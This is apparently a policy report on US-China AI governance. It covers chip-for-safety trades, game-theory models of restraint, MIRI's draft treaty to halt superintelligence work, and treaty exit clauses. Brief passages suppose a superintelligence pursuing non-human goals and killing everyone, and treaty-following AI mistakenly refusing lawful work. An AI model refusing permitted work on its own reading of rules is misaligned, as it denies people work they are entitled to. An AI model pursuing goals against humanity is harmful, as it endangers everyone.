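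Opponents in Washington have the opposite worry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States should reject any deal that loosens chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It notes that Chinese officials came to the Geneva talks in 2024 hoping to get the controls lifted. The two concessions are hard to compare, because China could withdraw a safety commitment in a day and still get years of use from chips already delivered.

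Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce this risk. If the United States sold 100,000 chips in ten equal quarterly batches and inspectors took two quarters to discover a violation, China would receive at most 20,000 chips after the violation began. Baker and colleagues suggest that if verifiers could confirm how a foreign customer used its chips, the United States might replace some bans on whole countries with limits on particular uses, and American companies could sell more. Neither arrangement would satisfy officials who object to China having the computing power at all.

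The exchange also depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge numbers of advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms removed that need, or if more computing power stopped producing better models. China could also weaken the inducement by making comparable chips itself.

### Treaty-following AI and the case for restraint

While chips serve as a reward for complying, treaty-following AI would make an agreement harder to break, because a government's own AI systems would refuse to help. Scher and Thiergart discuss this as a form of "model behavior specifications", shared principles that developers would build into their systems. It could matter if AI systems came to do much of a government's research and planning, because an official who wanted to start a forbidden project would then need to find people to do the work the systems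 had refused.

Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably build such behaviour into current systems after a few years of research, but that doing so may be extremely difficult with much more capable ones. The promise would reassure another government only if that government could confirm which model officials were using and test how the model behaved, so treaty-following AI would add to the need for verification. Designers would also have to decide how a system should act when a treaty was ambiguous. A refusal based on a mistaken reading could block lawful work, and each government would want its own lawyers to settle the meaning.

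Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that the two leading states, the United States and China, have reason to comply even without such devices, because mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both. (This is Craig Martin, not the Martin who wrote the treaty outline with Scholefield.) Their *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) contends that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

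In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, restraint is rational only if cheating brings a large enough loss later. Restraint is easier to sustain if racing is so dangerous that a state would rather hold back whenever its rival does. Suppose a state's payoff is 3 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and −2 if only its rival races. If it believes the rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p − 2 from restraint and p + 1 from racing, so restraint is better when p is above 0.75.

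In this version, neither government gains by racing while the other holds back, but a government that is only 60 percent sure its rival will hold back would still race. An audit that raised its confidence to 80 percent would persuade it to hold back too, without any threat of punishment. This result requires both governments to believe that racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and American officials who describe their lead as the country's best defence evidently don't believe that.

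## A proposed agreement to halt work towards superintelligence

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let frontier training continue unless auditors objected. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, want governments to stop it altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a halt that could last decades.

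Scher and colleagues fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. The term is narrower than "super intelligence" as American officials use it. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system reliably pursue human goals, and that one pursuing other goals could kill everyone. Experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance unacceptable.

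### The training limits

The draft defines ASI as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the working limits are compute thresholds:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports code, data and expected compute in advance; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
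| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Runs in the monitored band could use only techniques on an approved list. If anyone exceeded the limits without permission, the parties would presume an attempt to build ASI, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

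The ban's limit on training is well below the amount of computation developers already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Companies could keep running these models, partly because many are freely available and cannot be recalled, but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because no one knows how much training computation makes a model dangerous, and they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms. They point out that the naval powers of 1922 also set limits below the size of their existing fleets.

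### Registering chips and controlling their production

Governments would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The clusters would have to be kept in declared buildings open to inspectors. A company could keep its large data centre in place under monitoring, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely.

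Scher and colleagues calculate how fast clusters of different sizes could reach the ban, assuming that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their rated speed. Their timetable deals with the largest first:

| Cluster (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
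| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The timetable does not match the draft article, which gives each party 120 days to locate and consolidate all its clusters, including the smallest. A government that followed the timetable would be in breach for more than a year, and its rival could not easily tell honest delay from concealment. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty because sales records would not show where all of them are. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have reached China illegally.

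Parties would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

New chips would be monitored from the moment they were made. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The two leading governments could also cap annual production so that no party could stockpile chips for a sudden return to training. These controls are plausible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

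Taiwan is an awkward case because Beijing does not recognise it as a state. The draft proposes an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Restricting research

Limits on chips would soon lose their effect if algorithms kept improving. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, after three years, sixteen chips could do in 27 days what takes them two years now. A single discovery can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much compute as two average years of progress.

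The draft agreement restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips or better ways of making them. Officials would sort this work into a controlled category, which they would monitor, and a prohibited one. Parties could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

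Scher and colleagues cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Courts have still not settled whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. The government dropped its best-known case, against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb, before the Supreme Court could rule.

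American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

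### Why Washington and Beijing would be in charge

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore provide some time by itself, and the two countries also have the influence to bring in most other states.

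An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could admit others later. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

The council acts only by consensus, which weakens enforcement by giving a veto to the United States and China, the two governments best able to cheat. If American satellites spotted an unexplained building with a large power supply in Sichuan, Washington could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but the council would have to approve it, and China could refuse. China could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft thus departs from Baruch's insistence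 in 1946 that no veto should protect a violator.

Scher and colleagues rely instead on permanent inspectors at declared sites and on each country's intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned. The arrangement reflects what great powers will realistically accept. It also means the two powers would fall back on the tools they have today in a serious dispute.

### The book's treaty and the states outside

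MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website carries another version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters admit to being neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The training limits are the same, but many more governments would have a say:

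| Subject | Scher and colleagues' agreement | The book's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Challenge inspections | Every council member must agree | A majority is enough |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors approve in writing | An international agency approves; 30 days' silence counts as approval |
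| Information about declared runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
| Amendments | Council members agree | No party objects |
| AI chips for non-members | Denied unless authorised | Denied unless authorised |

Under the book's treaty, inspectors could enter the building in Sichuan over China's objection if eight members of a full council of fifteen agreed. But the United States and China would have only two of the fifteen votes between them on limits that affected their companies most, so neither would be likely to sign. The November version gives up some fairness and enforcement to make their signatures more plausible. Under that version, an Indian laboratory would need permission from American and Chinese officials for a fairly modest training run, even though India would have no vote on the rules.

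Both texts treat non-member states in almost the same way. Only members could own or operate AI chips and factories that might lead to ASI. By default, members would not sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members. They would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops.

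This is meant to make staying out unattractive. MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from non-members, and offer members access to the coalition's computers, technical help and a share of richer states' monitoring work. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The Montreal Protocol threatened non-members with milder restrictions, which covered only the chemicals it controlled and products containing them.

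It also had no equivalent of the drafts' "Protective Actions". Under the drafts, if credible evidence showed that any state was working towards ASI, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its aims in public, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a target that had never joined would not be bound by that promise.

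The drafts base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about how far the article allows a state to strike first. Training an AI model is very different from an armed attack, so many governments would probably regard a strike to stop the training as aggression, whatever the members had agreed.

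### From confidence-building to a halt

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe six stages, as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation. The first four lead to the agreement and the last two concern what follows:

1. The two leaders jointly renounce certain uses of AI, including being the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Both countries begin tracking chips and studying verification.
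2. They set up secure channels, tell each other in confidence every year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. They put the agreement into force, with other states.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make ASI dangerous.
6. They build it safely.

The incident channel announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although the two governments have not made the first stage's declaration on cyberattacks. So far they have taken the least demanding part of each stage.

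The annual disclosures in the second stage would be the first serious burden, and probably a heavier one for China. Each government would reveal the purpose and capabilities of its important systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of its data centres. Intelligence agencies can already find most sites with more than 10,000 advanced chips, so disclosing those would reveal little. But a truthful Chinese report would also show how many restricted chips the country had obtained, which would help American officials close the smuggling routes. The United States faces no comparable embargo, though it would reveal more about the leading models.

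The parties could reduce this drawback by exchanging reports on the same day and starting with large civilian sites. The United States could also promise not to use the reports to enforce its export controls, but China would have reason to doubt that promise because American officials would still know what the reports contained.

The fourth stage is much harder because both countries' companies would have to stop their most valuable research. Until then, both countries could keep training as they liked, and either could leave the process with its programme intact. Successful tests in the third stage would help, since governments are more willing to bargain seriously once enforcement looks possible, but the tests cannot make a government want a halt.

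MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, suggests three things that might lead governments to accept such an agreement: a crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies that united against an urgent common threat. The comparison is weaker than it looks because such allies usually faced an enemy whose army they could see, while the United States and China would be acting on a forecast, and each regards the other as a more familiar danger than superintelligence.

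A crisis could also make some governments less willing to halt work towards superintelligence. An AI system that caused great damage would show them how powerful such systems are, and some would become more eager to have their own. The alarm over Anthropic's model Mythos in the spring of 2026 helped restart talks between Washington and Beijing, but it did not lead either government to limit its developers.

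### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues list five costs of their own plan:

- The world would forgo useful AI capabilities.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Inspections could leak sensitive information.
- Industry and financial markets would lose money.
- Governments could misuse some of the controls for authoritarian purposes.

They judge these costs smaller than the risks of a race. Anyone who thinks extinction very unlikely could reasonably disagree, since the costs are nearly certain and the benefit depends on how likely extinction is.

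The United States would mainly lose the chance to extend its lead, since American companies could keep running their existing models and Chinese companies could not legally train replacements to match them. The list has no item specific to China, but China would face a similar freeze in second place. The naval ratio of 1922 offended Japanese officers by putting their country in much the same position. The restriction on advances in making AI chips might also stop Chinese manufacturers from copying what TSMC can already do, depending on whether an "advancement" has to be new to the world or only to the company.

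The agreement would expose many secrets. Developers would have to show foreign inspectors their training code and data for every run in the monitored band. The agreement would also cover military and intelligence data centres that were large enough, though inspectors could use less intrusive methods there. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that unequal treatment could make the agreement seem unfair.

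### Could the parties enforce it?

Some critics expect a country outside the agreement to continue development and overtake the countries that stop. MIRI concedes that even one reckless project could defeat the agreement's purpose, and that a few researchers who moved abroad could take much of the necessary knowledge with them. But it argues that outsiders could not train frontier models in a reasonable time without advanced chips. This argument is persuasive for most countries, since only a handful of firms can supply those chips, and it would hold for many years unless algorithms improved dramatically.

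The agreement offers less protection against a sudden breach by a member. Because it lets existing chips keep running, a country with 100,000 H100s could throw out the inspectors and reach 10^27 operations in just under four months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which could lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They decided to keep them for their benefits, trusting that good monitoring and a willingness to act would deter cheating.

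Their evidence for that willingness comes mostly from action against weaker states. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges in 2010. Neither case suggests that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, as Scher and colleagues accept, built a bomb despite sanctions.

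Delay would make enforcement harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. If algorithms kept improving over a similar period, the agreement would need a lower threshold and monitoring of many more, smaller clusters.

The draft limits training but leaves people free to use existing AI, on the assumption that it cannot do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would need more invasive controls once models became good enough to do so. OpenAI's proposal in September 2026 to measure how much research AI systems do by themselves suggests that the assumption may soon be wrong, if it isn't already.

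### Power over chips and people

A repressive government could make good use of an agency that knows where every large cluster is and whom researchers work for. The draft would also allow hardware that lets the Executive Council switch off chips remotely. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They propose narrow legal authority, international control and openness as safeguards, and note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports.

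The reply partly conflicts with their main argument, because if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obey, as they believe, a handful of people are unlikely to rule through one. It is more convincing for someone who is unsure whether a superintelligence would obey and fears both outcomes. It also barely addresses the concerns of other countries, which would be handing authority over an important technology to Washington and Beijing. The book's treaty addresses those concerns better, because its council has more members and most of them are elected.

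### Political will in 2026

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the agreement, acknowledge that governments do not want it. They wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, and they still say in the July 2026 conference version that the political will does not exist. They think leaders who understood the danger would act, and MIRI adds that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it. But a leader can understand the arguments and still doubt them, or fear a rival more.

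Support outside government has grown. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in favour of an internationally agreed pace of development.

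Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, followed on 12 September with an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

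Admitting evaluators is the only one of Amodei's steps that a company can take without waiting for its competitors, which helps explain why it attracted the firm promises. His proposal is far milder than the MIRI draft, since companies that agreed on a pace would still be moving towards more powerful systems. In 2023 he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The drafters argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, but a leader who shared Amodei's estimate might, like him, prefer a slower pace.

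President Trump rejected even the milder idea. By 14 September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. Less than two weeks later he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He can change his position, as he did in November when he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, and the first two stages of the MIRI plan would not require him to slow any company down. The fourth stage would, and because the council would act by consensus, he could block it alone. China's leaders have called for keeping AI under human control, but they have not said they would stop their own developers if the Americans stopped theirs.

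## How long limits last and how a state leaves

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could last decades. Before signing, governments would want to know who could decide that the danger had passed, and how they could leave before then. Finke considers both questions for a limit on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker AI powers have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, a government that broke the agreement would mainly risk its reputation.

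### Relaxing, ending and leaving

Suppose the agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. If the parties raise the limit to 10^25, they relax it, and all of them remain bound by the new figure. If they abolish the limit or raise it beyond anything a developer could reach, they end the agreement. A government withdraws if it gives notice and leaves by itself. Finke expects the parties to raise the limit gradually, with ending the agreement as the last step. He wants the agreement to end because it has achieved its purpose, not because a dissatisfied government walks out first.

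These distinctions are less clear in practice. If the United States withdrew, China would be very unlikely to keep to the limit alone, so withdrawal by either would probably end the agreement. A fixed limit also becomes looser as algorithms improve, but Finke's recommendation does not cover tightening it.

### Testing the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing limits by four tests. A condition is accurate if it is met only when developers and governments have dealt with the danger, even if companies try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. It is verifiable if there is no doubt about whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if governments can still change course when their view of AI changes. It has precedent if earlier treaties have used a similar condition successfully.

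Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about the other three tests, and little that Washington or Beijing did in 2026 suggests fear on that scale. His ratings are:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
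|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A fixed term, such as five years, has a clear end, but the passage of time alone does not make AI safe. Companies and campaigners could also concentrate their lobbying around the end date.

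Preparedness includes safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over 25 years with and without the agreement. But governments might weigh the dangers differently from the council, or be more or less cautious, and many would resent letting it decide. The council could instead judge narrower questions, such as whether developers can prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, or can explain all its outputs in terms people understand.

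A narrow test can still mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did within five days. A treaty that relied on the first trial would have loosened the limit too early. The high rating for accuracy therefore applies to the idea of preparedness, and Finke does not recommend any particular way to measure it.

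Governments could also monitor accidents and misuse involving the AI systems that were still permitted. One database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025 and attributes 211 of them to malicious actors. A year with few incidents would be weak evidence for lifting the limit, because it would show only that the permitted models were fairly safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident, and a government that wanted to lift it could conceal one. Given these problems, a "medium" rating for accuracy seems generous.

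A joint international project would let its members slow down without losing to a competitor. Scher and colleagues make such a project one of their conditions for ending the halt. Everyone could see whether the project existed, but it would still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the halt could end, that country could prolong the halt for everyone by staying out.

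Finke would impose the limits immediately and defer only the rules for loosening them, so that governments could first see how safety research progressed under the restrictions. The ozone negotiators also deferred a decision in 1985, but they postponed the limits themselves.

### Five years to agree on conditions

Finke recommends a five-year agreement that leaves the conditions for relaxing its limits to be decided later. During the five years, the parties would set up an organisation to propose these conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would decide whether to accept them. If they had not agreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

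States often give agreements a limited term because the future is uncertain. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of a 2016 book by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, reports that the typical international agreement has a limited term, as do over 80 percent of economic agreements. An earlier study of a random sample of agreements, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use limited terms more often when they are less certain what will happen.

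But if the parties cannot agree, Finke's version favours whoever wants to resume development. If the United States wanted to resume and China did not, the United States could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse the extension and be free of the limit without giving notice of withdrawal. If the limit instead lasted until everyone agreed to lift it, China could keep it in place indefinitely in the same way. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of signatories decide. This would stop a small state from blocking the others, but the group would almost certainly include both the United States and China. The parties could compromise by agreeing in advance that a deadlock would raise the limit by a modest amount.

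### Where the four months come from

Finke derives the notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was far behind but now has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories would want to be free to train larger models before that data centre was ready. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre was 12 months, but one company had completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke chose a notice period of four months.

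This leaves no time for the signatories to notice the project and decide what to do. If that took a month, a four-month notice period would release them a month after the data centre opened. The longest safe notice is the building time minus the delay before a signatory gives notice:

| Building time | Delay before notice | Longest safe notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
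| 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |

Finke acknowledges that the four-month figure assumes building times stay the same, and that they could fall if the agreement covered smaller data centres. He assumes a limit equal to roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The limit of 10^24 in the MIRI draft is far lower. A thousand H100 chips could reach it in 12 days, and a company could probably install that many in an existing building within weeks. At that limit, four months would be much too long for Finke's purpose. Better monitoring would make a longer period more workable, because signatories that saw an outsider buying chips could give notice before it started building.

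If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state could then leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, usually with twelve months' notice (Huysmans and Crombez 2016, *Exit Clauses*). Otherwise the state would have to claim a fundamental change of circumstances, and lawyers disagree about whether that claim works in practice. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden rise could qualify. But the rule excludes changes that the parties foresaw, which would include this one if the negotiators had read his proposal.

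### Exits from earlier treaties

Four treaties that limited weapons had very different exit clauses:

| Treaty | Duration | Notice for leaving | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until 31 December 1936 | Two years; no reason needed | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, ending the treaty for everyone two years later |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, then the parties decide | Three months, with reasons | The parties made it permanent in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and again in 2003 |
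| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months, with reasons | The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 |
| START (1991) | 15 years, with five-year extensions | Six months, with reasons | It expired on 5 December 2009 |

These dates and periods follow the treaty texts and the official notices. Finke's appendix wrongly gives six months as the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it misdates Japan's notice.

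The three nuclear treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Helfer notes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that few treaties outside arms control require a reason for leaving, and that those which do generally let the departing state judge whether its reason is good enough. In 2001 President Bush said the missile treaty hindered protection against attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia could not veto this judgement, but the day after the American exit it declared that it was no longer bound by a separate agreement, START II. A government leaving an AI agreement could likewise cite a foreign data centre as its reason, even if others considered it harmless.

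North Korea exploited a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal rules. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended it a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Many states still do not recognise the withdrawal. An AI agreement should say that a suspended notice period starts again from the beginning. Otherwise, a government could suspend its notice a day before a four-month period ended and keep the option of leaving on one day's notice for years.

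START shows the danger of relying on a deadline. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011, fourteen months after START expired, and in the meantime the United States and Russia had no treaty inspections of each other's nuclear forces. New START allowed one extension of up to five years, much like Finke's two. The parties agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without formally withdrawing, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026.

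The naval powers, by contrast, could not lawfully leave their treaty for more than fourteen years after signing. Finke cites the treaty's relative success as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause when no outsider is a threat. Japan left on the earliest permitted date, so the rule may have delayed its departure, but it did not make the Japanese government want to stay.

### Does an easy exit help?

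*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau 2010) studied a random sample of 142 treaties. According to Helfer, 60 percent had exit clauses; almost all the human rights treaties did, but fewer than half of the security treaties. Most clauses required six or twelve months' notice. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016) found that 70 percent of agreements in a broader sample let a party withdraw. Only about 6 percent had no withdrawal clause, no time limit and no escape clause (one that lets a state temporarily suspend its duties).

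Koremenos and Nau also found that notice periods tend to be longer when the parties have strong incentives to break a treaty. Parties to an AI limit would have such incentives, yet Finke's four-month notice period is shorter than about 70 percent of those in their data. His reason is the speed of construction, and some arms treaties have managed with three months. But short notice mostly benefits the state that leaves, because the remaining states need time to prepare.

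Treaties are also more likely to have a waiting period, during which no state may leave, when governments worry about keeping their own promises later. Finke's recommendation has none, so a new American president could abandon it four months after taking office if he could cite an extraordinary event. A waiting period can delay a government that is determined to leave, but it can't keep it in permanently. The Paris climate agreement barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. The United States left as soon as those rules allowed, rejoined, and later gave notice again.

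Helfer argues that exit clauses persuade more states to join and let them accept deeper commitments, because each knows it can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But each also knows that its partners can leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examined 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with longer notice periods, although few agreements had them. The right to leave on four months' notice would be less attractive to Washington once it considered that Beijing would have the same right.

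Easy exit can also limit how much states should promise. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents an economic model in which the depth of cooperation affects the chance that a state will leave, and the best agreement always stops short of full cooperation. For AI, this favours a looser limit that governments might keep over a strict one they would soon abandon. But the looser limit might be too loose to prevent the danger.

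In the repeated game, an easy exit weakens compliance by lowering d, the weight a state gives to the next quarter. Suppose d would be 0.98 for a patient government if the agreement were certain to survive. With a 5 percent chance of collapse each quarter, d is 0.93, well above the 0.84 needed for compliance when cheating takes four quarters to detect. If an easier exit raises that chance to 15 percent, d falls to 0.83, and cheating becomes the better choice.

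A fixed term creates a similar problem near its end. If inspectors need a year to discover a violation, they will not find cheating that begins in the fifth year of a five-year agreement until after the agreement has expired, unless the parties renew it. Companies could also prepare for expiry without cheating, because a limit on training runs does not stop them from buying chips. A firm that doubled its stock every year would have 32 times as many chips after five years and could use all of them once the agreement expired. MIRI's proposed caps on chip production would slow this stockpiling, and raising the limit gradually would leave companies less to gain from waiting.

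A notice period makes leaving openly less harmful than cheating, because the other parties know the date and can resume training at the same time. But if the period is too long, a government that fears a country outside the agreement may cheat instead of giving notice. Finke chose four months with that fear in mind, although he thinks it likely that every country able to host frontier development would sign. If they all did, the United States and China would have more reason to worry about each other than about an outsider, and a longer notice period would suit them better.

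## Which measures get negotiated, and why

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. Of the six main measures that governments have discussed or researchers have proposed, the two rivals have accepted only incident alerts. The last column of the table below covers only agreements between rivals.

| Measure | Is the duty equal? | Is the cost equal? | Can the other side see compliance? | When does the benefit come? | Has a rival pair agreed to it? |
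|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Yes | No; the state with more incidents reveals more | Only if the incident crosses the border | With the first alert | Yes, the United States and China in September 2026, without agreed triggers |
| Shared evaluation | Yes on paper, but a few institutes lead | No; the state with the best unreleased models exposes more | Partly; others can repeat tests on open models | Within months | No; most members of the network are friendly |
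| Compute reports | Yes | No; the leader reveals more about its models, China more about restricted chips | Partly; data centres are visible, but their work is not | After several rounds of reports | No |
| Compute limits | Depends on the formula | No | Only with inspections or new devices | Once developers would otherwise exceed the limit | Not for AI; naval rivals limited tonnage in 1922 |
| Chip access | No; one side delivers chips, the other accepts oversight | Hard to compare | Deliveries yes, later use hardly | On delivery for the buyer, over years for the seller | No |
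| A halt | Yes | No; the leader stops extending its lead, the follower stops catching up | Least of all; inspectors must follow research as well as chips | Years later, if it prevents a disaster | No |

The two governments chose alerts, which differ from the other measures mainly in how little a government loses if it complies and its rival does not. Equal duties do not explain the choice, because compute reports and a halt would also bind both governments equally. Visible compliance does not explain it either, since a government could keep quiet about an accident inside a laboratory and never be found out.

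Suppose an honest government loses 1 unit of security each quarter that a rival conceals its incidents. If the concealment goes unnoticed for eight quarters, the government loses 8 units. It might lose 20 units each quarter that a rival secretly exceeds a compute limit, so it would lose 80 even if inspectors discovered the violation after only four quarters. The naval powers that agreed to limit their fleets in 1922 also had a lot to lose if a rival cheated, but they could watch one another's shipyards.

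*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* describes a similar pattern in environmental treaties, where negotiators usually prioritize provisions that every major participant can accept over a coherent design. A channel with no agreed trigger, staff or message format is roughly what remains when negotiators leave out everything in dispute. But one measure accepted by one pair of rivals is weak evidence for any general rule.

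### Equal rules with unequal effects

Suppose state A has 100 units of computing power for AI and state B has 20. Three simple rules would treat them identically:

| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | Ratio | Gap | Who would call it balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 | 80 | A, because neither side gives up any chips |
| 50 percent cut | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 | 40 | A, because both give up the same share |
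| Common ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 | 0 | B, because both may have the same amount |

A would prefer the freeze to the cut. B could welcome the smaller gap that the cut would leave, but would still object to having only a fifth as much computing power as A.

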